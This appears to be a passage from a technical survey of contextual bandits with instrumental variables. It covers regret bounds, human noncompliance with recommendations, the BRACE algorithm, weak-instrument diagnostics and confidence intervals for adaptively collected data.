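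| | IV-Greedy | BanditIV | OFUL-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | One vector per arm | One shared vector | One shared vector |
| Known before the choice | Features | Instruments | Features |
| Regret compares arms by | Observed features | Predicted features | Observed features |
| Minimum number of instruments | Kp | p | p |
| Margin condition | Yes | No | No |
| Order of the bound, without logarithmic factors for the last two | log T | k√T | √(pkT) |

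The margin condition accounts for most of the difference in T. A bandit with two arms and no features illustrates this. If one arm is better by Δ, a good algorithm needs on the order of log T/Δ² tries to detect the difference and loses Δ each time. It also cannot lose more than ΔT in total. Ignoring constants, its regret is the smaller of log T/Δ and ΔT. Over a million rounds, this gives:

| Gap Δ | Approximate regret |
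|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 280 |
| 0.0037 | 3,700 |
| 0.0001 | 100 |

For any fixed gap between arms, regret eventually grows like log T. But the gap that produces the most regret shrinks as T grows, and regret at that gap is of order √(T log T). The same algorithm can therefore have a logarithmic bound for each problem and a bound of roughly √T over all problems. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) proves both a gap-dependent and a gap-independent bound for a single UCB algorithm.

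In IV-Greedy's bound, the constants from the margin condition and the strength of the instruments play a role similar to that of 1/Δ. They are fixed as T grows, but they can be very large. The bounds for BanditIV and OFUL-IV hold no matter how common near-ties are.

The margin condition would also reduce regret in the shared-coefficient problem. If the data satisfy Della Vecchia and Basu's varied-data condition and the instruments remain valid among the chosen arms, squared estimation errors are of order k log t/t. With the margin condition, a greedy policy's expected loss in round t is of the same order, by the earlier calculation for exogenous features. Summing over rounds gives total regret of at most order log² T for fixed p and k.

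## When people do not follow the chosen arm

Many algorithms can only recommend an arm. A doctor may overrule the recommendation, a patient may not take the pills, and an app user may ignore a prompt. If their reasons also affect the outcome, the treatment taken is endogenous. The recommendation can then serve as the instrument, provided it affects the outcome only through the treatment taken.

The learner creates this instrument in every round by choosing an arm. Given the recorded features, that choice is unrelated to the person's unrecorded traits. Kallus (2017) built a bandit model on this idea in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, published in 2018. Della Vecchia and Basu credit that paper with bringing instruments to bandits.

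### Compliance types and the compliance matrix

In the model, each person has a compliance type, which fixes the treatment they would take after each possible recommendation. With a treatment and a control, there are four types. Compliers do what the learner recommends, always-takers take the treatment regardless, never-takers refuse it regardless, and defiers do the opposite of the recommendation. The learner observes the treatment taken and the reward but not the type, so it cannot distinguish a complier from an always-taker when someone takes a recommended treatment.

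Each entry P(z, x) of the compliance matrix P is the probability that a person takes treatment x after recommendation z, so each row sums to 1. If everyone complies, P is the identity matrix and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

### Crediting the treatment taken

When someone ignores a recommendation, the algorithm needs a rule for which arm to credit with the reward. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) compares three rules: credit the recommended arm, credit the treatment taken, or count only the rounds in which the two agree. Crediting the treatment taken can speed up learning, but it can also lead to linear regret.

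One of their examples has rich, healthy patients who always take a treatment and poorer, less healthy patients who take it only on recommendation. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Untreated poor patients score 0 and treated rich patients score 0.75. Suppose 40% of patients are rich. If the learner recommends the treatment to everyone, treated patients average

0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15.

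Untreated patients have an average reward of 0, so a learner that attributes each reward to the treatment taken keeps recommending a harmful treatment and loses 0.15 per round. Using only the rounds in which patients follow the recommendation gives the same comparison and leads to the same mistake. Attributing each reward to the recommendation avoids this mistake, because recommending no treatment yields an average reward of 0.30.

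Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine the rules. Three bandits each use one rule, and a fourth learns which of the three to follow. This keeps regret sublinear. In simulations based on the International Stroke Trial, one version saved 9.2 more patients than random assignment, while the best method that ignored compliance saved 7.9 more.

Stirn and Jebara's *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) assumes that the treatment taken may depend on the recommendation and the recorded context, but not on anything unrecorded that affects the reward. Under this assumption, it is correct to credit the reward to the treatment taken. The algorithm estimates the compliance matrix and the treatments' success rates separately, then multiplies them to value each recommendation. Regret is defined by comparing recommendations rather than treatments.

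The main simulation has two treatments with success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and people do the opposite of the recommendation with probability p. The gap in success rates between the two recommendations is 0.5 × |1 − 2p|, so it falls from 0.5 with full compliance to 0.1 at p = 0.4. Ordinary Thompson sampling's regret grew as p approached one half, while the version that observed the treatment taken did as well or better at every p. That version was also the best of three methods in simulated trials of 20,000 patients based on the stroke data. But these simulations draw outcomes from the unconfounded model, so they do not test the assumption that there is no confounding. In the example with rich and poor patients, this version would make the same mistake as any other learner that attributes the outcome to the treatment taken.

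Stirn and Jebara also consider a learner that cannot see which arm people actually took. The data then identify only the product of the compliance matrix and the success rates, and many combinations of the two fit equally well. In one test, their algorithm for this case had a median regret of about 6 but a mean of 32, because a few runs had very high regret.

### When the best recommendation is not the best treatment

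Suppose a website promotes one of two subscription plans, A or B, and wants customers to renew after a year. If everyone had plan A, 40% would renew, and if everyone had plan B, 60% would. Many customers distrust promotions and tend to choose the plan the website isn't promoting.

| Promoted plan | Choose A | Choose B | Renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0.52 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 0.46 |

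Suppose plan B is better, but more customers choose it when the site promotes plan A. The site should then promote A, and a bandit that treats promotions as arms will learn to do so without a model of why it works.

This reversal requires more defiers than compliers. Kallus proves that with two arms and no defiers, the best recommendation is also the best treatment for compliers, because the recommendation can change only their outcomes. Everyone else takes the same treatment whatever the learner recommends.

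The best treatment for compliers may still be wrong for the population as a whole. Suppose instead that half the customers follow the promotion and half always choose A.

| Group | Share | Renewal rate on A | Renewal rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the promotion | 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Always choose A | 50% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Promoting plan A gives a renewal rate of 0.45, and promoting plan B gives 0.40. But if the site could put everyone on one plan, the renewal rate would be 0.45 with A and 0.60 with B.

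With more arms, there are more possible targets. In a three-arm example from Kallus, five-eighths of people are compliers. The others take treatment 1 when recommended treatment 1 or 2, and treatment 2 when recommended treatment 3.

| Arm | Average reward if everyone takes it | Average reward if the learner recommends it | Compliers' average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.875 | −0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.625 | −2.125 | −1 |
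| 3 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 2 is the best for everyone to take, recommendation 3 earns the most, and treatment 1 is best for compliers. Kallus defines a separate kind of regret for each benchmark:

- Intent-to-treat regret compares the learner with the best single recommendation. An ordinary UCB policy on recommendations keeps it logarithmic.
- Static treatment regret compares the learner with giving everyone the best single treatment. It can be negative. Here, always recommending arm 3 beats that benchmark by 0.625 per round because it steers the noncompliers to their best treatment.
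- Compliers' regret counts only compliers and compares them with their best treatment. Always recommending arm 3 costs 0.625 per round by this measure.

A fourth kind of regret compares the learner with a policy that gives each type its best treatment. This regret usually grows linearly for every algorithm, because the learner cannot observe types and no single recommendation suits them all.

If the best recommendation differs from the best treatment for compliers, no algorithm can keep both intent-to-treat regret and compliers' regret sublinear. Kallus prefers compliers' regret for clinical trials because good evidence may persuade more patients to comply after the trial.

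### Inverting the compliance matrix

Let g be the vector of average rewards after each recommendation, and μ the vector of average rewards if everyone took each treatment. In the first subscription example, g is (0.52, 0.46) and the two are linked by

0.4μ(A) + 0.6μ(B) = 0.52 and 0.7μ(A) + 0.3μ(B) = 0.46.

Solving these equations gives μ(A) = 0.4 and μ(B) = 0.6, the true values. In general,

g = Pμ, so μ = P⁻¹g,

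if P has an inverse. With a constant effect, this is 2SLS with the recommendation as the instrument.

The equation g = Pμ depends on homogeneity, meaning that the average difference in reward between any two treatments is the same for every compliance type. The types may still differ in their overall average reward, as the rich and poor patients do in the earlier example. In that example, recommending the treatment lowers the average reward by 0.15 and raises the share of patients who take it by 0.6, so dividing −0.15 by 0.6 gives the correct effect of −0.25.

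In the second subscription example, homogeneity fails. Inversion gives 0.45 for plan A, which is right, but 0.35 for plan B, whose true value is 0.60. The estimated difference of −0.10 between plan B and plan A is correct for customers who follow the promotion. More data of the same kind cannot correct the estimate for the population, because the other customers never try plan B.

Kallus uses inversion in two algorithms. One recommends the treatment with the highest estimated μ, except in randomly chosen rounds, whose probability falls in proportion to 1/t. The other keeps trying every recommendation on a fixed schedule. Under homogeneity, both have compliers' regret of order log T, but only if the user sets the amount of exploration using two unknown quantities, the gap between treatments and the smallest singular value of P. A version that estimates these quantities has no guarantee.

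### How low compliance increases the error

With two treatments, let c be the difference that the recommendation makes to the share of people who take B. It equals the share of compliers minus the share of defiers. The estimated effect of B relative to A is the difference in average rewards divided by c, so any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/|c|. If the learner makes each recommendation equally often over n rounds, the standard error is about

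2σ / (|c|√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward after subtracting the effect of the treatment taken. The next table uses σ = 0.5, which is typical of a yes-or-no outcome, and assumes that people follow both recommendations equally often.

| People who follow the recommendation | c | Rounds for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2,500 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 62,500 |
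| 55% | 0.1 | 250,000 |

The regret bounds in Kallus grow in the same way, like 1/c² in this symmetric case.

*Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Non-Compliance* (Oprescu, Cho and Kallus, 2025) derives the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples when compliance depends on recorded features. The formula averages 1/c² over the population, where c is compliance, so groups with low compliance dominate it. If c is 0.9 for half the population and 0.1 for the other half, the average is about 51. If c is 0.5 for everyone, it is 4. Mean compliance is the same in both cases, but the first experiment needs roughly 13 times as many people for the same precision, ignoring a term for differences in the effect between groups.

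They also show that the learner should make each recommendation with a frequency proportional to the standard deviation of the adjusted reward that follows it. In their illustration, outcomes without treatment have twice the noise of outcomes with it, and nobody can get the treatment without a recommendation. With full compliance, the best design recommends treatment to a third of people. As compliance falls towards zero, this share rises towards half, because both groups then consist mostly of untreated people.

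The AMRIV method learns this split during the experiment and estimates the average effect for the whole population. It assumes homogeneity only among people with the same recorded features. In 1,000 simulated experiments with 2,000 people each, its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, while an adaptive method that attributed each outcome to the treatment taken remained biased no matter how many people took part. AMRIV is designed to estimate the effect precisely, not to limit the reward lost during the experiment.

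### BRACE and its three objectives

Della Penna (2026) argues that the designer should choose the objective before the algorithm. The paper's algorithm, BRACE, offers three objectives: finding the best recommendation for the current system, finding the best treatment for a future system that can assign it directly, or reporting valid intervals for the value of treatments.

BRACE works as follows:

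1. Make recommendations uniformly at random, in phases that end at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.
2. At the end of each phase, estimate g and P for every context and calculate limits on their errors.
3. For the recommendation objective, commit to a policy once its lower limit exceeds the upper limits of all the others.
4. For the treatment objective, invert P only in contexts that pass a stability check. Elsewhere, use the interval from 0 to 1, which covers every possible reward. Stop when one treatment policy is clearly best.
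5. For the reporting objective, keep exploring and publish the latest intervals.

A context passes the check, or is "certified", if

‖P̂⁻¹‖ × a ≤ 1/2,

where P̂ is the estimate of P, a is the error limit for its rows and the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. In the symmetric two-treatment case, the norm is 1/|c|, so the error limit must be at most half of |c|. With one context and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 630 rounds when c = 0.5 and about 17,000 when c = 0.1. Because BRACE checks only at the end of a phase, certification would come at rounds 1,024 and 32,768.

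A certified context can still have an imprecise estimate. If it only just passes, its interval extends 0.75 in each direction, which is almost useless for a reward between 0 and 1. BRACE does not name a best treatment until the intervals are narrow enough to separate the policies.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all intervals are valid at all times and BRACE never commits to a wrong policy. It needs on the order of K/(νΔ²) rounds to find the best recommendation, up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms, ν is the probability of the rarest context and Δ is the gap between the best policy and the next best. Finding the best treatment takes up to L² times as long, where L is the largest norm of P⁻¹ in any context.

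The treatment guarantees depend on homogeneity, which the stability check does not test. In the second subscription example, P is easy to invert, so BRACE would certify it and, with enough data, declare plan A the better treatment for everyone.

Della Penna tested BRACE and several variants with 10 runs per scenario and either 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Scenario | Result |
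|---|---|
| Easy problem, high compliance | Regret of 167 for BRACE on recommendations, against 0.95 for a UCB policy that credits the treatment taken |
| Current system limits what patients receive | Best recommendation earns 0.69 and best treatment 0.90; BRACE finds that treatment in 9 of 10 runs |
| Recommendations barely affect the treatment, small gap | BRACE abstains; other methods choose the wrong treatment in 10% to 70% of runs |
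| Homogeneity fails | Best recommendation earns 0.95; methods based on inversion choose a treatment worth 0.45 |
| Third recommendation added to a weak pair | Width of the interval falls from 1.07 to 0.18 with a variant that can use the extra instrument |

The first and third rows show that BRACE explores for so long that it loses far more reward than simpler methods on easy problems, but it avoids confident mistakes on hard ones. Its perfect coverage in weak cases is not very informative, because an interval of width 1.07 is wider than the full range of rewards. The last row suggests that a more useful response to abstention is to find another recommendation that changes behaviour more.

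A stricter variant of BRACE also abstained in the scenario where homogeneity fails, probably because its intervals were wide, not because it detected the failure. More data could narrow the intervals and remove this protection.

### Several treatments and changing compliance

Homogeneity matters even more with three or more treatments. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, proves that without homogeneity, ordinary randomisation cannot identify the effect of one given treatment relative to another for any fixed group of people, even under several common restrictions on how people respond to assignment.

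Compliance can be complicated in practice. Kaji tabulates an Ethiopian experiment that assigned communities to microfinance, family planning, both or neither. Of the 3,174 household observations in communities assigned to family planning alone, 56% were in places that received only that programme and 38% in places that received both. The inverse of the full compliance matrix has a norm of about 2.8, so under homogeneity, inversion would magnify errors in the average outcomes by at most that factor. Without homogeneity, the estimates could also be biased, and a larger sample would not fix that.

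Kaji proposes asking people which treatment they prefer, then randomising with a somewhat higher chance of that treatment so that they have a reason to answer honestly. Anyone who rejects the assigned treatment gets their preferred one. Among people who prefer A, the experiment identifies the effect of A relative to B for those who would accept B if assigned to it. A bandit could use the stated preference as a feature, but the paper studies a single experiment and gives no regret bound.

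All these methods assume that P stays the same. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026) model health apps in which past recommendations and past adherence both affect whether a patient complies later. Frequent prompts may tire patients, while exercise may become a habit. A compliance matrix estimated under one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

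The UCB-BOLD algorithm tracks each patient's capacity for engagement and plans ahead. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. On synthetic patients modelled on a trial about sedentary behaviour at work, its average regret in the worst cases was a half to a third of the next-best method's. For some types of patient, simpler rules that ignored the future did well enough. The model assumes that the app observes the patient's engagement directly, so it handles changing compliance but not hidden confounding.

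### When a bandit on recommendations is enough

A plain bandit that treats recommendations as arms uses only the reduced form, so it doesn't need homogeneity or an invertible compliance matrix. It also works if the recommendation affects the outcome directly, because that effect is part of the reward. This approach is enough if the learner will keep making recommendations through the same system, to similar people who respond in the same way.

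*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) studies a driver-assistance system that suggests an acceleration but leaves the driver in control. The best suggestion is the one that leads to the best driving, even if drivers don't follow it exactly. The system already knows how good or bad each acceleration is. It learns how drivers respond to each suggestion from records of past responses, with noise added to protect their privacy. In simulations with synthetic drivers, it outperformed a system that assumed full compliance.

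A plain bandit also finds the best treatment for compliers if there are two treatments and no defiers. A designer can rule out defiers by letting people get the treatment only after a recommendation.

The learner needs the effects of the treatments themselves if someone will later assign them directly, as with the membership levels, or if compliance is likely to change. In the first subscription example, suppose customers come to trust the site and 80% choose the promoted plan. A site that knows μ can immediately calculate that the renewal rate will now be 0.44 if it promotes A and 0.56 if it promotes B. A bandit that has learned only the old values of the promotions would keep promoting A until new data corrected its estimates.

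In the second example, the site cannot learn from promotions alone how customers who always choose plan A would respond to plan B. It would need to know this before moving everyone to B. To find out, it could offer a randomly chosen group a discount large enough to make these customers switch, or withdraw plan A for a small random sample.

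## Checking the instruments and reporting the coefficients

More data can make up for a weak instrument but not for an invalid one, so anyone who runs or reviews a bandit with instruments should start by examining the argument that the instruments are valid. Before launch, they should then check the strength of the first stage and run a simulation with known coefficients. Once the algorithm is running, a few statistics show whether its data still support the regression. The intervals reported at the end depend on all of these checks.

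### The argument for exclusion

The exclusion condition rules out any direct effect of the instrument on the reward. Suppose z also raises the reward directly by 0.4 in the four-case example. Switching z on then raises the average reward by 2.4 and the feature by 2, so 2SLS gives a slope of 1.2 instead of 1, however large the sample.

*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) compares weak and invalid instruments in simulations. With valid instruments, the bias shrank as the sample grew, and it was around 0.001 once the first-stage F-statistic, a measure of instrument strength, reached 50. When the instrument also affected the outcome directly, the bias grew with the sample even though F was 100. This happened because the simulations hold F fixed, so a larger sample implies a smaller effect of the instrument on the feature, and 2SLS divides the direct effect by that smaller effect. In a bandit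 whose instrument has the same effect on the feature in every round, the bias would stay constant while F rose.

Randomising an instrument makes it independent of people's existing traits, but it can still affect the reward other than through the variable it is meant to change. To check for this, the shop that sends discount vouchers could send another random group a friendly message without a discount. If the message raises clicks but not spending, contact alone affects the reward, which here is clicks. The shop could then send everyone the message and randomise only the discount.

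If an instrument was not randomised, the written argument should list every other route that could link it to the reward. For example, rising energy prices may make raw materials more expensive and also leave customers with less money for restaurants. Recording energy prices as a feature could close that route. If a plausible route remains open, the team should not use the instrument.

### Weak instruments and the first-stage F-statistic

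The F-statistic compares the variation that the instruments explain with the variation they leave unexplained. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the formula

F = γ̂'Z'Zγ̂ / (qσ̂ᵤ²),

where γ̂ holds the first-stage coefficients, q is the number of instruments and σ̂ᵤ² is the variance of the first-stage residuals. If the regression includes exogenous features, the user first removes their influence from the endogenous feature and the instruments.

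A small F matters because the first stage also fits noise. Suppose that d = s + u and the reward is d + u, so the true slope is 1. Ten instruments determine s, which has variance 0.01, while u has variance 1. OLS overestimates the slope by about 0.99. Over n rounds, the first stage picks up about 0.01n of real variation from s. But each of its ten estimated coefficients also fits about one unit of variation in u, which is the confounder. The average 2SLS bias is therefore roughly

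10 / (0.01n + 10).

The last column of the table adds a direct effect of 0.2s on the reward.

| Rounds | Expected F | 2SLS bias, valid instruments | 2SLS bias with the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The F-statistic is the same with and without the direct effect, so it provides no evidence about exclusion. With valid instruments, the 2SLS bias is about 1/F of the OLS bias, so adding instruments can increase the bias by lowering F. Adding 90 irrelevant instruments would reduce F after 10,000 rounds to 2 and return the bias to 0.50. Teams that construct instruments from thresholds and interactions should keep the list short.

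The usual rule is to distrust instruments with F below 10. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) traces this rule to a 1997 result by Staiger and Stock. For one instrument and one endogenous variable, an expected F above 10 keeps the bias within 10% of the OLS bias, and nominal 95% intervals cover the true value at least 85% of the time, so they may miss it up to three times as often as they should. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, the false rejection rate stayed close to 5% even at F = 5, except when confounding was strong.

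### Strength for every arm

Joint 2SLS has a separate first stage for each product of a feature and an arm indicator, and each needs its own F-statistic. A team can calculate these before launch, because features and instruments do not depend on which arm the algorithm picks. Using logged features and instruments, the team works out which arm a provisional rule would choose in each round, then regresses the resulting products on the instruments. This requires no reward data beyond what was used to set the provisional rule. Since F − 1 grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, an F of 3 after 500 rounds implies about 11 after 2,500.

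Joint 2SLS can fail to separate the coefficients even when every regressor has a high F-statistic. Suppose that in the four-case example z is 0, 1 or 2, two arms share a baseline, and a coin flip chooses between them. After 650 rounds, the expected F for each arm's product with d is about 100, but joint 2SLS cannot separate the two slopes because random choices violate the rank condition. The Cragg–Donald test, which Londschien describes as a multivariate version of the first-stage F-test, checks whether the instruments move all the regressors independently.

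The products also have very uneven variance because each is zero whenever the algorithm uses another arm. When errors have unequal variance or are correlated over time, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends the "effective" F-statistic of Montiel Olea and Pflueger as more informative than the conventional one.

If the instruments are weak, the team can collect more data, drop uninformative instruments or assume that some coefficients are the same for all arms. With more instruments than coefficients, it can also replace 2SLS with limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML), which reduces the bias towards OLS. Making the first stage more flexible is riskier. *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS* (2025) tested methods such as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and found that they can leave more bias than ignoring endogeneity.

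### Overidentification tests

When there are more instruments than coefficients, different subsets of the instruments give separate estimates, which should agree. The J-test checks this by regressing the 2SLS residuals on the instruments. In its simplest form, the statistic is the number of rounds times the R² of that regression. The simulation by Li and colleagues has nine instruments and six coefficients, so the statistic has three degrees of freedom, and the test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds about 7.8.

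The J-test can detect a badly constructed instrument. For example, suppose the shock is the earlier one, which averages +1, −2 and +1 when z is 0, 1 and 2, and there is a single arm with d = 2z + u. The instrument z gives the correct slope of 1, but the indicator for z = 2 gives 1.5, because the shock is 1.5 higher on average when z = 2 and d is 3 higher. These slopes differ, so the J-test will reject with enough data.

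The J-test cannot detect errors that all the instruments share. In the table above, each instrument's direct effect is 0.2 times its effect on the feature, so every instrument gives a slope of 1.2 and the test finds no conflict. The J statistic is always zero when there are exactly as many instruments as coefficients. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* notes that with a single instrument, neither F nor J can distinguish a weak instrument from one that violates exclusion.

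A rejection does not identify the cause either. The rewards may be nonlinear, or the arms may have different shocks. The team should re-estimate the model, leaving out one group of instruments at a time, and reconsider the argument for the group whose removal changes the coefficients.

### A simulation with known coefficients

The last step before launch is to run the production code on simulated data whose true coefficients the team has chosen. The features and instruments should come from real logs where possible. The shock should be correlated with the features, and the tests should include both linear and curved versions, as well as versions shared by all arms and versions specific to each arm.

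The team then records how often the 95% intervals contain the true coefficients. Over 1,000 runs, correct intervals should contain them about 93.6% to 96.4% of the time. If coverage is too low and gets worse over longer horizons, the estimates are converging to the wrong values. A common cause is a coding error, such as multiplying predicted features by the arm indicator instead of predicting the product. Coverage that is wrong by a similar amount at every horizon suggests that the standard errors are miscalculated.

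The team should also plot the distribution of final estimates from all runs. Two separate peaks mean the algorithm can settle on different rules, which an average would hide.

### What to monitor during the run

The first statistic is each arm's share of recent rounds. If an arm's share falls towards zero, the algorithm may have wrongly stopped choosing a good arm or correctly stopped choosing a bad one. To find out, the team can assign that arm at random in a small fraction of rounds and run arm-specific 2SLS on those rounds, which joint 2SLS can also use. If the arm turns out to be worse in every context, the team should remove it from the menu and the regression.

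The second is the smallest singular value of the average product of features and instruments,

Ṽ'Z / (t − T₁).

Li and colleagues explain that this matrix becomes nearly singular when the algorithm stops choosing an arm. Its smallest singular value depends on the units, so each column should first be scaled to a mean square of 1 in a reference sample. The value's trend is more informative than its level, because sampling noise keeps it above zero even when the instruments cannot identify the coefficients.

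| When the number of rounds quadruples, the value | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| stays about the same | The instruments separate the regressors | Continue |
| falls by about half | The instruments cannot separate some regressors, and only noise remains | Find other instruments or estimate fewer coefficients |
| falls to about a quarter | The algorithm no longer uses some arm | Assign that arm at random for a while, or remove it |

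The third check compares estimates from randomly assigned rounds with those from all rounds since the random phase. Arm-specific 2SLS is valid on random rounds even if each arm has its own shock, whereas joint 2SLS requires a shared shock. If the two samples do not overlap, the test statistic for a coefficient is

(α̂ joint − α̂ random) / √(SE² joint + SE² random),

and values beyond about ±2 suggest a problem. Arm-specific shocks are one possible cause, and a change in behaviour since the random phase is another. The team should rely on the random rounds until it knows which. Agreement does not confirm exclusion, however, since a direct effect of the instrument biases both estimates.

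This comparison needs many random rounds. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the stated distributions imply a standard error of about 2.6/√n for the first arm's coefficient on d after n random rounds. An 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.57, the size of the error in arm-specific 2SLS, would require roughly 170 random rounds. At about 1.4 in lost reward per round, the check would lose around 240 in total, close to the entire regret of IV-Greedy over 20,000 rounds. This loss matters less over a longer horizon.

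### Intervals for IV-Greedy and IV-UCB

Li and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their regret theorems, the final estimates of both algorithms are approximately normal:

√(T − T₁) (α̂ − α) → N( 0, σ²(Σ\*vz Σzz⁻¹ Σ\*vz')⁻¹ ).

Here σ² is the variance of the reward shock, Σ\*vz is the matrix from the rank condition, and Σzz is the average product of the instruments with each other. This is the textbook 2SLS variance for data that the optimal policy would generate. The adaptive choices do not change it because the algorithm's policy approaches the optimal one.

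The 95% interval for coefficient j is

α̂ⱼ ± 1.96 σ̂ √Ω̂ⱼⱼ, with Ω̂ = (Ṽ'PṼ)⁻¹,

computed on all rounds after T₁. The corollary that Li and colleagues print multiplies the standardised error by an additional √(T − T₁). This appears to be a mistake, because Ω̂ already shrinks as rounds accumulate. Taken literally, the extra factor would make the intervals in their simulation 141 times too narrow, and they would contain the true value only about 1% of the time. The reported coverage shows that the simulation used the correct scale.

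| Policy | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals, six coefficients |
|---|---|
| IV-Greedy | 95.5% to 96.1% |
| IV-UCB | 95.4% to 96.0% |
| Randomise-then-commit | 91.3% to 94.2% |
| Arm-specific 2SLS, UCB | 0% |
| OLS, UCB | 0% |

The last two policies have zero coverage because their estimates are precise but wrong. For the first arm's coefficient on d, a typical OLS estimate is more than 40 standard deviations from the true value. Narrow intervals from such a policy are not evidence that its coefficients are right.

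Randomise-then-commit has nearly correct coverage, but its intervals are wide because it estimates its coefficients from only 50 rounds. Coverage is also a poor measure of rare failures. If one run in 1,000 abandons an arm, coverage can change by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a report should also include the smallest arm share.

### Intervals for ε-BanditIV

Zhang and colleagues also derive a limiting normal distribution for ε-BanditIV, in which all arms share the coefficient vector β. Their variance is

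E[w²] (Γ' E[zz'] Γ)⁻¹, where w = u'β + e.

This w is the reduced-form error, which combines the errors of both stages. The textbook formula replaces E[w²] with E[e²], where e is the reward shock alone. Londschien, for instance, estimates the error variance from R − Xβ̂, using the actual features X. Zhang and colleagues use R − ZΓ̂β̂, which has the predicted features ZΓ̂ in place of X.

The textbook version is the right one for 2SLS. When both stages use the same rounds, the estimation error is exactly

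β̂ − β = (Γ̂'Z'ZΓ̂)⁻¹ Γ̂'Z'e.

The first-stage residuals do not appear because least squares makes them uncorrelated with the instruments in the sample. In the four-case example, w = 2u and e = u, so using the combined error doubles the width of the interval. If the true slope were −1 instead of 1, w would be zero and the interval would have zero width, even though β̂ still varies from sample to sample. Using the combined error can make intervals too wide or too narrow. Analysts make the same mistake when they run the two stages by hand and copy the standard errors from the second-stage regression.

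Zhang and colleagues tested their intervals in 1,000 trials of 1,000 rounds each. Coverage was 94.4% with two instruments and 94.6% with one. These figures are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. With the coefficients and distributions they describe, the combined error would make the intervals 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide, and coverage would exceed 99%. The trials may have used the textbook variance instead.

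Their second method, a re-randomisation test, does not rely on a normal distribution. To test whether β equals some value τ, it takes these steps:

1. Draw a new sequence of arms according to the algorithm's own selection probabilities.
2. Change each reward to R + τ'(x_new − x), the reward the new arm would have given if β were τ and the shock stayed the same.
3. Re-estimate β from these data, and repeat the process 200 times.
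4. Reject τ if fewer than 5% of the new estimates are larger in absolute value than the original one.

The confidence interval consists of the values that the test does not reject. It contained the true coefficient in 96% of trials with two instruments and 94% with one. But there were only 50 trials in each case, so the results are compatible with true coverage from about 85% to 99%.

As printed, the test can reject only values closer to zero than the estimate. If τ is much larger, nearly all the new estimates exceed the original one and the test accepts τ. The test therefore gives a lower limit on the size of the effect, but no upper limit. Comparing each new estimate's distance from τ with the original estimate's would give both limits.

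The method also needs the features of arms that the algorithm did not choose, and enough randomness in the algorithm's choices. IV-Greedy makes no random choices after its random phase, so the test would have little randomness to use.

### When the policy does not converge

Normal confidence intervals for adaptive data usually rely on the assumption that, for any given context, the probability of choosing each arm approaches a fixed value. Guo and Xu call this policy convergence in the 2025 version of their paper. Without it, the variance of the estimate can depend on what happened early in the run.

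The problem with LinUCB appears in a simple environment where the context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Arm 0 has an average reward of 1/2 in both contexts, and arm 1 has 1/12. The algorithm wrongly assumes that each arm's reward is proportional to x, with no intercept. It was run 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, always giving each arm at least a 1% chance of being chosen. The final coefficients formed two separate groups, as did the probabilities of choosing an arm at x = −4.

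Each group corresponds to a self-reinforcing rule for choosing arms. If the algorithm mostly uses arm 0 at x = 1, it estimates a positive slope and predicts a negative reward for that arm at x = −4, so it uses arm 1 there. If it mostly uses arm 0 at x = −4, it estimates a negative slope and avoids that arm at x = 1. Arm 0 is better in both contexts, and either rule loses about 0.2 per round.

The inverse-probability weights that Guo and Xu use remove the bias but not the instability. In one group of runs, an arm has a 1% chance of being chosen at x = −4 and a 99% chance at x = 1, and in the other group these probabilities are reversed. If noise dominates the errors, the weighted estimate for that arm is about 3.7 times as variable in the first group as in the second. Pooling the errors over all runs therefore mixes two distributions with very different spreads. The researchers found that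 the pooled errors were clearly not normally distributed, although they were when the algorithm chose arms at random.

Smoother selection rules reduce the risk. LinUCB can switch completely from one arm to another after a tiny change in its estimates, while Boltzmann sampling gives every arm a probability that rises gradually with its estimated reward. The 2026 revision by Guo and Xu finds that such rules are more stable if they are smooth enough. It also replaces the fixed minimum probability with a weaker condition, which allows the probabilities of some arms to keep falling as long as they do so in a regular way.

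A team can look for this problem by running several independent copies of the algorithm on random shares of its traffic. If the copies settle on different rules, the team should not report the usual normal confidence intervals for the coefficients.

For joint 2SLS with a shared shock, the Anderson–Rubin test offers an alternative that Londschien recommends for weak instruments. For any proposed coefficients α, it computes

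AR(α) = [(n − q)/q] · (R − Ṽα)'P(R − Ṽα) / (R − Ṽα)'(I − P)(R − Ṽα),

where n is the number of rounds. At the true coefficients, R − Ṽα is just the shock, which valid instruments cannot predict. The confidence set contains every α for which the statistic is small enough. If the instruments and shocks are independent from round to round and the shock's variance is constant, the statistic at the true α has the same distribution whichever arms the algorithm picked. The set is therefore valid in large samples even if the policy never converges. It becomes very wide or unbounded when the data contain little information about an arm. It covers all the coefficients jointly, so an interval for just one of them, taken as its range within the set, tends to be wider than necessary.

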